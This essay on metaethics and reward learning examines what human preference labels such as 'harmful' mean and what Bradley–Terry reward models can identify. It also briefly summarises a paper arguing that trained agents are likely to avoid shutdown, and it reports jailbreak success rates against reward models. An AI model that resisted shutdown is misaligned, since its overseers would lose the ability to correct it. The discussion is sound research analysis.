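Error theorists think that people who call things wrong are trying to describe a feature of the world, but that nothing has this feature. McPherson and Plunkett compare them to atheists, who think that religious people are trying to talk about God but that there is no God. If error theorists are right, every "wrong" label is false, on old and new cases alike. A network could still learn a good deal from such labels. For example, a network trained on the records of seventeenth-century witch trials might accurately predict whom a court would convict, even though none of the accused were witches.

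Error theorists disagree about whether to abandon moral talk, keep it because it is useful, or reform it to remove the error. Developers have the same options when they write instructions for judges. OpenAI's switch from "potentially harmful" to narrower questions is roughly what a reformer would recommend, although OpenAI made it for practical reasons.

Expressivists think that a judge who calls a response wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a property of the response. On this view, no fact independent of people's attitudes makes a label on a new case correct, and a model can learn only which responses these judges disapprove of. Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start from the same account but defend ordinary talk of moral truth. They hold that "it is true that the refusal was wrong" adds nothing of substance to "the refusal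 was wrong", so an expressivist can consistently say both.

Relativists and contextualists think that moral words describe things relative to a standard, which can vary between groups or conversations. In an example from Horgan and Timmons, Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith says that the national president is not. Both can be right if they mean the presidents of different countries. Similarly, whether "wrong" applies to the refusal on the ward would depend on whether the relevant standard was the crowdworker's, the hospital's or the nurse's.

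OpenAI's labellers disagreed about roughly a quarter of comparisons. A realist has to say that each disagreement involves a mistake, unless the two responses were equally good, while a relativist can say that many involve no mistake because the labellers were applying different standards. On this view, a reward model trained on their choices would learn a blend of those standards, which might not match any individual labeller's.

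Constructivists hold that moral facts exist but that people's attitudes generate them through some procedure. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe a simple version in which the moral facts are whatever people would still accept after reflecting with full information. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong is then mistaken if such reflection would make her give up that belief. A label on the nurse's case is correct if people would endorse it after this kind of reflection, but a reward model learns from clicks they made before reflecting.

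*Against Coercion* (2026) observes that not even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists agree on a list of values that RLHF could train a model to follow. It proposes deriving such a list from a social contract that could be stable even if there are no objective moral truths. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to proposals like this in general, because constructivists disagree radically about which procedure is right and records of human behaviour can't show which of them is correct.

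### From irrealism to indeterminacy

One might argue that irrealism implies indeterminacy. If there is no property of wrongness, the responses that judges call wrong may have only these judges' disapproval in common. The judges never formed an attitude toward the refusal on the ward, so nothing settles whether the label "wrong" applies to it.

Error theorists can reject this conclusion. As Schroeter and Schroeter point out, an error theorist can hold that everyone who uses a moral word attributes the same property, but that nothing has that property. Similarly, "witch" has a definite enough meaning for historians to be confident that it applied to nobody. An error theorist can therefore say that the judges' word has determinate content, which settles every new case in the same way because the word never applies.

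The argument threatens expressivists more seriously, but attitudes are natural facts and can be very regular. Dale and Saad mention etiquette, where we readily accept that our attitudes settle the facts and that different attitudes would have led to different facts. A network trained on judgements about manners might learn to recognise forms of rudeness that weren't in its data, such as taking a phone call during a wedding toast, and its verdicts would be correct by the only standard there is. But if custom doesn't settle whether it is rude to leave a chatbot without saying goodbye, more data about existing customs won't reveal the answer.

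For an expressivist, then, the labels can be as determinate as the judges' attitudes. If nearly all the crowdworkers were disposed to disapprove of refusing a nurse, their attitudes cover her case even though nobody asked them about it. If their reactions would depend on the order in which they saw the responses, their attitudes may not settle it. Expressivists also face the familiar problem of saying which dispositions count as mistakes. (McDowell used shapelessness against views of this kind, since the attitudes might follow no neutral pattern.)

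Realists can hold that the refusal was wrong, or that it wasn't, even if nobody's attitudes settle the matter. Expressivists lack this option, so an expressivist who finds that the judges had no relevant attitude can only ask them, or somebody else, to form one.

Quasi-realists may add that wrongness is a property in a deflationary sense, where saying that the refusal has the property of being wrong is just another way of saying that it was wrong. A developer who disapproves of the refusal can then complain that the model missed its wrongness. But this doesn't help her find out what the model learned, because a deflationary property doesn't explain why the judges clicked as they did or why the network's scores follow one pattern rather than another. To explain that, she would have to look at the judges' attitudes and at the network.

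### From realism to determinacy

Realism does not imply determinate content either. In CoinRun the goal was objective, and the player still learned a different one. Likewise, there could be a fact about which responses are wrong while a reward model tracked refusals instead. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) makes a similar point about benchmarks that test models on moral questions. Researchers who build such benchmarks assume that there are moral facts and that people can know them. The paper argues that even if they are right, current approaches will fail because the examples that models see in training differ from the situations they would face in the world.

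Some forms of realism also posit too many properties to help show what a reward model's score measures. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, discusses Timothy Williamson's view that properties are so plentiful that any normative predicate corresponds to one. On that view, wrongness exists, but so presumably does quarmfulness, so the existence of wrongness is no reason to think that a model's score measures it. Some realists even accept a degree of indeterminacy. As Väyrynen notes in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Boyd allowed that "good" might refer partly to one thing and partly to another if communities developed incommensurable ways of achieving human flourishing.

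Realism does provide a standard that every judge could fail to meet. Spizzirri argues that if there are objective moral facts, the alignment problem becomes "one of estimation rather than specification". In specification, developers decide what counts as wrong, while in estimation the answer already exists and the labels are evidence about it. Suppose that each response has a true degree of badness v on a 100-point scale, and that each judge's rating misses it by about 10 points in a random direction. The average of n ratings then typically misses by 10/√n points, which is 1 point with 100 judges. But if the judges also share a bias of b points, the average behaves like this:

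$$\bar{x} \approx v + b \pm \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a shared bias of 5 points, the average will be about 5 points off however many judges the developers hire.

Spizzirri doubts that realism would make estimation feasible. Realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and there is no agreed way to check whether a model has tracked those facts or only a biased sample of human behaviour. A judge's click might express a deep commitment, a whim, social conformity or a misunderstanding, and the recorded data would be the same in each case. Spizzirri concludes that we can't infer what people ought to choose from data about what they do choose. Naturalists can partly answer this by pointing out that "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, yet people discovered that they refer to the same substance. Naturalists would still need a way to discover which natural property wrongness is.

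Evolution is one possible source of shared bias. Dale and Saad introduce the worry with the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once swallowed a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has justification for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection similarly shaped human values, favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Some versions target all moral values, while others target particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species.

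Most developers aim at what Dale and Saad call a psychological target, such as what people prefer, rather than the moral truth, partly because preferences are much easier to measure. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because people may prefer a system that discounts attitudes with a suspect origin. Dale and Saad also argue that views on which moral facts depend on attitudes don't necessarily avoid it either. On a constructivist view, learning where an attitude came from might lead people to drop it on reflection.

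These arguments concern whether judges' beliefs are justified, and an unjustified belief can still have determinate content. The woman in the example is definitely thinking about baobabs and Australia. If debunking arguments succeed, "wrong" may still have a determinate meaning, but the labels are poor evidence about what it applies to. Boyd's theory is an exception, because he held that a word refers to a property only if people's beliefs about that property tend to approximate the truth. If evolution had kept our beliefs about wrongness from doing so, "wrong" would not refer to wrongness.

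### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Intuitively, its inhabitants' word "water" refers to XYZ. Causal theories of reference explain this well, since the inhabitants use the word in response to XYZ.

Horgan and Timmons use a similar story against Boyd. As Väyrynen tells it, people on Earth apply "good" to whatever maximises overall happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to decide what to do and to criticise each other, but they apply it to acts that they could will as a universal law. If different properties regulate the two communities' uses of "good", the causal theory implies that the word refers to a different property in each community. But suppose a visitor from Earth says that killing one innocent person to save many is good, and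 a Moral Twin Earthling says that it isn't. They seem to disagree, whereas in the water case they would be talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd's kind of realism turns into relativism. They call a relativist account "chauvinistic" if it treats genuine disagreements as differences in meaning.

Two AI companies could be in this position if one company's crowdworkers counted withheld help as harm, the other's counted only what a response contains, and both companies used the scores to make harmful responses rarer. If "harmful" refers to a different property for each group, the two reward models could rank the nurse's responses in opposite orders without either being wrong. If it refers to the same property for both groups, at least one of the models learned from mistaken labels.

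Väyrynen thinks that Boyd can answer the objection. If the two communities' views about what is good would converge as they went on reasoning, Boyd's theory implies that both were referring to the same property and that at least one had a worse view of it, which matches intuition. If their views would still differ even without bias or accident, the communities must differ in some other way. Perhaps one uses the word for another purpose, starts from much worse beliefs or relies on worse methods of reasoning about goodness. Then it isn't clear that both are talking about goodness, so intuition doesn't count against the theory.

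If Väyrynen is right, what the two groups of crowdworkers mean by "harmful" may depend on what they would say after much more thought. If they would agree after seeing how patients fared, they could have been referring to the same property all along. But the reward models learned from their earlier clicks, and would keep ranking the nurse's responses in opposite orders until somebody retrained them.

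*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) describes a person in hospital after a spaceship crash. Investigators trace the ship to a planet where overall happiness regulates the use of moral words, and the staff infer that the crash has impaired the patient's moral judgement. Pushing a man off a bridge to save others still seems wrong to the patient, and it would be strange to change one's mind about this because of a report on where a spaceship came from.

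Learning the origin of a reward model seems much more relevant. If a developer found an unlabelled one on an old server, knowing whose judgements it had learned would help her interpret its scores, much as a "kg" mark helps someone read a set of scales. Externalists about AI content would expect this. Origin may matter more here because the developer only wants to know what an instrument measures, whereas the person in hospital is trying to decide what is right.

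### Whether guiding action fixes reference

Realists who want to say that both communities are talking about the same thing could appeal to how each community uses its word for "right". Matti Eklund discusses a principle he calls Referential Normativity: if two words play the same role in guiding deliberation and action, that role ensures that they refer to the same property. If the communities' words for "right" share that role, they would refer to the same property, however differently people applied them.

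Eklund thinks realists need this principle if they believe reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Without it, two communities could use "right" to guide action in the same way but refer to different properties, and each could speak truly. The realist wants to ask which community has got things right, but if she uses her own word "right", she is asking only about the property it refers to in her community. Eklund stays neutral on whether the principle is true.

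Schroeter and Schroeter reject it. They argue that an interpretation of someone's words has to help explain how that person thinks. For example, reading Theresa May's "Brexit" as referring to the number three would not help explain her decisions. The interpretation also has to set a standard that the speaker can fail to meet, as May did when she believed she could deliver Brexit. Knowing only that a community uses a word to guide action does not justify assigning the word one exact property. The word might instead refer to a property that differs from that one only in remote possible cases, refer to different properties in different contexts, or express an attitude without referring to anything.

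A reward model's score guides action in one sense, since training makes high-scoring responses more common whatever the score measures. If that role were enough to fix reference, every reward model would refer to the same property, rightness, in every context. This would include the refusal detector, the model that rewarded apologies, and even a model whose scores a programmer had reversed by mistake. Most reward models would then be very inaccurate about rightness. Their content would be determinate, but it would fail the Schroeters' first test because it would not explain the scores.

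A defender of Referential Normativity could reply that a score doesn't play the kind of role the principle requires. People deliberate about what is right, feel guilty about what they have done and act on their conclusions, whereas a training program just adjusts parameters. Lu (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holding that an AI would have its own ethics only if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them, and that learning to earn more reward points doesn't qualify. This reply may protect the principle, but then we can't use it to determine what a reward model's score refers to. A harmlessness score also differs from "right" in that developers often combine it with other scores before using it to train a chatbot.

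Clarke-Doane argues that fixing the reference of moral words wouldn't settle what to do. Even if we knew everything about what we ought to do, and everything about what we "ought-twin" to do, using the corresponding word from Moral Twin Earth, we would still have to decide which to follow. This is true even if one property is more natural than the other. In an example Clarke-Doane borrows from Eklund, one community's word "tasty" happens to track a chemical element and another's doesn't, but this doesn't show that the first community has better taste. He thinks only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because for them, judging what one ought to do is already a matter of deciding what to do.

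Developers could face a version of this choice if they had two accurate reward models, one for harm including withheld help and one for harm only in what a response contains. If a philosopher of language proved that the English word "harmful" refers to the first property, the developers would know how to label the models, but they would still have to choose which one to train a chatbot with.

### Rewards as goodness or as reasons

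Knoks and Slavkovik ask what kind of evaluation a reward could express in reinforcement learning generally. Rewards come in degrees, so they can't stand for rightness or wrongness. The two main remaining candidates are that a reward measures how good an action is, or that it is a reason for taking the action. The second fits poorly because there are usually several reasons for and against an action, and different kinds of reasons, such as a promise or an injury, don't simply add up like numbers.

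Goodness fits better, but a single reward allows an action to be good in only one respect. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good for immediate pleasure and bad for health. One number can combine these considerations, but they can't be recovered from the number alone.

Calling a reward function moral doesn't make it moral. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem from an earlier paper, in which an AI doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. The problem's "true" ethical utility function gives 1 point for baking in one state and 3 points for killing in another. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if this function really defines what is moral, killing the three people is the morally best act in the second state.

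In their general account, a positive reward can mean that an action is good, a negative reward that it is bad, and zero that it is neutral. The scores of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula can't be read this way, because only the differences between them are meaningful. If the answer that gives the nurse her dose scores 3 and the refusal scores 1, the scores don't show whether either answer is harmful.

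## Mathematical results on what preference data determine

Because judges compare only responses to the same prompt, a reward model's scores could shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing any of its predictions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. These shifts are not identifiable from same-prompt comparisons, so collecting more such comparisons would not determine them.

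### A free constant for every prompt

Take any reward function r and add an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

For two responses to the same prompt, the added amount cancels:

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so reward functions r and r′ that agree on these differences predict the same choices and have the same loss on any set of comparisons.

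Suppose a harmlessness model scores two responses to a request for burglary tips and two responses to the nurse, giving less harmful responses higher scores.

| Prompt | Response | Score | Score after adding 10 to the nurse's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burglary tips | Refusal | 3 | 3 |
| Burglary tips | Tips | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse | Dose | 0 | 10 |
| Nurse | Refusal | −2 | 8 |

Both columns predict that judges will choose refusing the burglar over giving break-in tips 88% of the time, and telling the nurse the dose over refusing at the same rate. In the first column, telling the nurse the dose ranks as more harmful than giving the burglar tips. In the second, it ranks as less harmful than refusing the burglar. All four comparisons between a response to one prompt and a response to the other are reversed, yet no judge's choice is evidence for one column over the other.

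This makes no difference to an ideally trained chatbot. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the practical lesson that developers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects on a policy, and not by its raw scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train chatbots on preference data without a separate reward model, proves that reward functions differing only by f(x) have the same optimal policy. The best policy under the usual penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

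$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Adding f(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every response to a prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

The constant matters when comparing responses across prompts. A company might block every response below a fixed score, or use average scores to decide whether its hospital assistant is safer than its consumer chatbot. The constant also matters if "harmful" names one property that comes in degrees, because burglary tips and a missing dose could then differ in how much of that property they have. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt provide no information about that difference.

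A technical detail of training can set the constants in a finished model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained reward models with an extra term involving the squares of the scores, a common way to keep scores small. If two scores must differ by 2, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are 1 and −1. A network that could score each prompt separately would therefore give 1 and −1 to both pairs in the table, which would rate giving burglary tips exactly as harmful as refusing the nurse, though no judge expressed that opinion.

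*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, describes identifiability in terms of a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. If judges compare responses only within prompts, the graph has a separate piece for each prompt, and each piece has its own free constant. If Anthropic's 42,000 harmlessness comparisons all had different prompts, there would be 42,000 free constants. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of data that compare poems only with poems and code only with code, and states that comparing the value of a poem with that of a program on this basis "is not grounded".

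Developers could connect the pieces by asking judges to compare responses to different prompts. They could also ask whether single responses clear a fixed bar. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each response an average value r and a spread s. Pairwise choices can't identify both, but knowing how often the response clears each of two bars, τ₁ and τ₂, can:

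$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad k = 1, 2$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a response clears a bar at 0 about 84% of the time and a bar at 1 half the time, then r and s are both 1.

This works across contexts only if judges keep the same threshold for "acceptable". If they use the word as people use "old", with a different threshold for each kind of case, their answers for the ward and for consumer chat won't be on the same scale. The developers would get definite numbers for both settings, but a difference between them might reflect a stricter threshold rather than more harm.

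### When missing information matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether such gaps matter. Let R* be the true reward function, f(R*) the data it would produce in unlimited amount, and g(R*) whatever the developers want to compute from it, such as the best policy. A learner can end up with any reward function R′ that would have produced the same data. The data are sufficient if every such function gives the same result:

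$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

They apply the test to agents that act over many steps and receive a reward for each step from one state to the next. An episode's value is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. Which aspects of the reward remain undetermined depends on the kind of data.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments of behaviour | Rewards for steps that can't happen |
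| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can't reach, and changes that cancel out over an episode |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |
| The behaviour of an agent that takes every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

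Noisy judges provide more information than perfect ones about how much better one response is, because they make mistakes more often when the gap is small. Judges who never made mistakes would all pick the better response whether the gap was 2 points or 0.02.

The changes that cancel out over an episode add reward when an agent enters a state and remove it when the agent leaves, so only the amount attached to the starting state remains. When judges compare episodes with different starting states, that amount has to be the same for all of those states for the comparisons to stay the same. A chatbot's starting state is the prompt, and judges compare responses to one prompt at a time, so the amount can differ between prompts, as in the burglary example.

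Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the developers only want the best policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they give only the order of outcomes. In environments that involve chance, an agent also has to know how much better one outcome is than another to decide which risks to take.

Ambiguity in a reward can be harmless in training but serious in a new environment. Suppose an agent deletes folders, and half the folders in its training environment have a backup. The true reward is 1 for deleting a folder with a backup and −9 for deleting one without, which averages −4. Rewards of −9 with a backup and 1 without, or of 91 with and −99 without, have the same average, and the optimal behaviour in training is the same for all three. In a new environment where 90% of folders have a backup, the averages become 0, −8 and 72, respectively.

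Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data reveal only the average reward of each action, then for any value, some reward function fits the data and gives the action that value once the odds of its outcomes change. This ambiguity affects everything that can be learned from watching an optimal agent. The result requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, not just on the action itself.

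Comparisons of fragments reveal more about the reward because they show what each outcome is worth separately, but they don't determine the rewards for steps that were impossible in training. The reward for a hospital prompt that no judge saw is similarly undetermined. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls partial identifiability the main obstacle to using learned rewards for anything beyond their usual application.

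Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, which is a reason to collect labels on the ward as well as in chat. But all these results assume unlimited data and judges whose errors exactly match the model's assumptions.

### Values and mistakes

Crowdworkers who picked responses with dead links may have valued links for their own sake, or valued honest sources and not checked. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour alone could settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π:

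$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since one can define a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. Suppose a worker always picks the response with more links. She might want nothing and click by reflex, want exactly the clicks she makes and choose perfectly, or hate links and reliably pick what she likes least.

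One would expect a preference for simpler explanations to rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and show that all three are about as short as any explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account would have to say how much the worker cares about honesty, how often she checks links and how tired she gets, so it is probably longer. (They argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

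Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The hypothesis that the worker wants harm and always acts against her wishes is therefore only a couple of minus signs longer than the hypothesis that she wants to avoid harm and mostly succeeds. Watching her in more situations doesn't help distinguish them, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation.

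The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express operations like reversing a sign in a few symbols, but "reasonable language" has no agreed definition.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for pairwise choices. It treats the log-odds ℓ of picking response i over response j as the sum of two parts:

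$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

Here v is how much a judge values each response, β is how much she attends to that value, and η is a default towards one response. Suppose 73% of judges pick the refusal over the dose, so the log-odds ℓ is about 1. They may attend fully to value (β = 1), have no default (η = 0), and value the refusal 1 point more. Or they may attend half as much (β = 0.5), value the *dose* 2 points more, and have a default of 2 towards refusing. Both explanations give a log-odds of 1, and the paper shows that any values can fit the data with suitable defaults. A larger network or more of the same labels can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can a prior unless it restricts attention or defaults.

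People infer one another's preferences and often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model includes the normative assumption that judges pick the response they value more at least half the time. This rules out a judge who hates links and always picks responses that contain them, but not a judge who values honest sources and doesn't check them.

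*Preference Identification* (2018) shows that, under strong assumptions, finitely many choices can reveal a person's preferences as precisely as an experimenter wants, though utility functions are harder to identify. One assumption is continuity, which roughly means that people rank very similar options similarly. Preferences over text can badly violate this, because adding "not" to a dosing instruction changes only three letters but may kill the patient.

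### The training-compatible goal set

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines an agent's training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions for which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state visited during training. For the CoinRun player, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Rewards for states the player never visited can take any value, as long as they don't change which actions were best in training.

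The definition doesn't specify which goal in the set the agent has, so to get a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set. They then consider an agent that can either shut down or carry on in a new situation. Suppose there are n states that it can reach and keep returning to. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for any of those n states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, without changing anything about training. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on, which is 90% if n is 9. The argument also requires that the agent can't get back to any state from training, that no reward is negative, and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

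Krakovna and Kramar present the random draw as a simplifying assumption, but it would be a bad one for reward models. The ten hospital pairs have 1,024 possible labellings. If training picked one at random, the model would get about five pairs right on average, and would get all ten right less than once in a thousand tries. It would do just as badly on new pairs from consumer chat, since the training labels don't logically determine those either. Real reward models beat chance on such pairs, so training must favour some functions over others.

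"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are two descriptions of goals, but each corresponds to many reward functions that differ in states the player never visited. A uniform draw can therefore be over descriptions or over functions, and that choice determines whether half the draws or nearly all of them favour the coin.

Even without the draw, the developers could rely on a ranking of the nurse's two responses if every goal in the set implied it. They wouldn't need to know which goal the model had learned. If the goals imply different rankings, the training record can't determine which ranking the learned goal implies.

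### Judges with different standards

The results so far apply even if all the judges have the same values, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study judges whose values differ. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the judge is, which instructions she received, or what day it is.

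With unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

Suppose developers sample three responses to the nurse. Response A gives the exact dose, B gives a cautious range and tells her to check the ward's chart, and C refuses. Sixty percent of the judges think directness matters most and rank A over B over C. The other 40% worry about impostors and rank B over C over A.

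| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (exact dose) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (cautious range) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (refusal) | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Suppose that among three options, A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C unanimously. The reward model ranks B first because B has the highest total vote share across its two comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that wins every head-to-head contest.

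The fitted model also predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, when only 40% do. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the fitted scores reproduce each response's *average* win rate, not the result of each pairing, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Here that puts B about 0.31 points above A, which corresponds to the 58% prediction.

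If the developers never sample the refusal, A wins with 60% of the vote and the model scores it 0.41 points above B. The judges' preferences and the two responses are the same as before, so the order reverses only because of a third response that may never appear in use. The "helpfulness" score is closer to a measure of how well a response does on average against the other responses sampled. A cautious language model would refuse the nurse far more often than a blunter one, so the ranking the reward model learns can depend on which language model wrote the responses.

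Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the developers again include the refusal and add three paraphrases of B, and judges split evenly between versions of B. A's total is now 5 × 0.6 = 3.0, while each version of B gets 0.4 + 1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.9, so A ranks first again. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a case study with language models as judges, duplicates affected the reweighted scores much less than the standard ones.

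Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. The two rankings can differ when a few judges care much more than the rest. In their example, a college-advice chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 point to the others, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of students prefer a response without it.

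Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even unlimited ones. Procaccia and colleagues show that with only two judges, the learned scores can differ by any amount from the average of the judges' own scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) constructs cases in which the response with the highest learned reward has almost no average value compared with the best available response. That is a failure only if average value is the right standard, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

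Anthropic's data contain hidden context if developers combine the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, because the reward model's input doesn't show which of the two the judge was assessing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on each set and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%.

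They also trained models that give each response a range of values instead of one score. On the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, the features available to the model explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The lower figure showed that two standards were mixed together, although nobody had labelled which was which. Judging responses by the low end of their range cut the jailbreak rate of one such model from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

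### What an even split means

Suppose judges split evenly between the dose and the refusal. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that three very different groups of judges could produce this split. In the first, every judge finds the choice close and might choose either response. In the second, half the judges firmly prefer the dose and half firmly prefer the refusal. In the third, every judge thinks neither response is better, or can't say, and picks at random because the form requires an answer.

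They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall balance of opinion but, unless opinion is unanimous, neither how much of the disagreement is lasting nor how many judges would rather not choose. Two changes to data collection supply what is missing. The first is to ask the same judge twice. If different judges disagree with each other more often than judges disagree with themselves, the gap measures lasting disagreement:

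$$D_{\text{different judges}} - D_{\text{same judge}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here τ runs from 0 to 1. In the firmly divided group, two judges disagree half the time and no judge disagrees with herself, so τ is 1. In the other two groups, judges disagree with themselves as often as with each other, half the time, so τ is 0. The second change is to let judges answer "neither", which distinguishes those two groups.

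Developers could average the wavering judges' answers, build separate models for the two firm camps, and look for a better question for the third group. One would also expect to find indeterminacy in the third group, since its members may have no view about whether withholding a dose counts as harm. But "neither" could equally mean a tie, Chang's parity, or a wish to move on to the next question, and the method doesn't distinguish these. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data built to match their assumptions.

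Developers might instead fit several Bradley–Terry models at once, one for each type of judge. According to the review of the model, a mixture of two types is not always identifiable. But if there are at least five items and judges compare all of them, randomly chosen values would almost never give an unidentifiable mixture.

### From unidentified to indeterminate

These theorems describe the whole set of functions that fit the data. Training returns one function from that set, so none of the theorems shows that a trained reward model has indeterminate content.

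Inductive bias helps to choose that function. Proofs about Bradley–Terry scores usually let each response have any score, whereas a network uses the same parameters for every prompt and can't adjust 42,000 constants independently. Pretraining narrows the choice further. A language model trained on a lot of text about burglary and nursing may start with a tendency to score burglary tips lower, and the preference data don't correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out only one kind of bias, a general preference for short programs. A network that learned from text what people assume about one another's mistakes might share the biases that are needed according to their theorem.

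If pretraining sets the constants, however, the judges' choices are no evidence that the constants are correct. A model that ranks the dose as less harmful than burglary tips may be right, but its accuracy on comparisons within prompts is no evidence of this, since a model with the opposite ranking could be equally accurate.

Identifiability wouldn't guarantee determinate evaluative content either. Even if unlimited data fixed every score in consumer chat, including the constants, those scores might fit "declines the request" and "less harmful" equally well.

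Whether a gap in the data is also a gap in content depends on what determines content. If the labels actually given are the only standard of correctness, there is no correct way to rank a missing dose against burglary tips, and the network's constant is neither right nor wrong. Externalists, who think that the score inherits the meaning of the judges' word "harmful", can say that the word already ranks the two and that the network's constant may be a mistake, even though the mistake could not be detected from any amount of data of the same kind.

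## What human labels show about the words helpful and harmful

If a reward model's score gets its meaning from the judges' word "harmful", it matters whether the judges all applied that word by the same standard. Anthropic's published comparisons are poorly suited to checking this, because they don't show whether a second judge would have picked the same response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons, with only one person judging each prompt. Other datasets have several judges for each item, and some projects have published the instructions their judges received.

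### Instructions to judges

Companies normally keep labelling instructions private. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert links to a copy he recovered.

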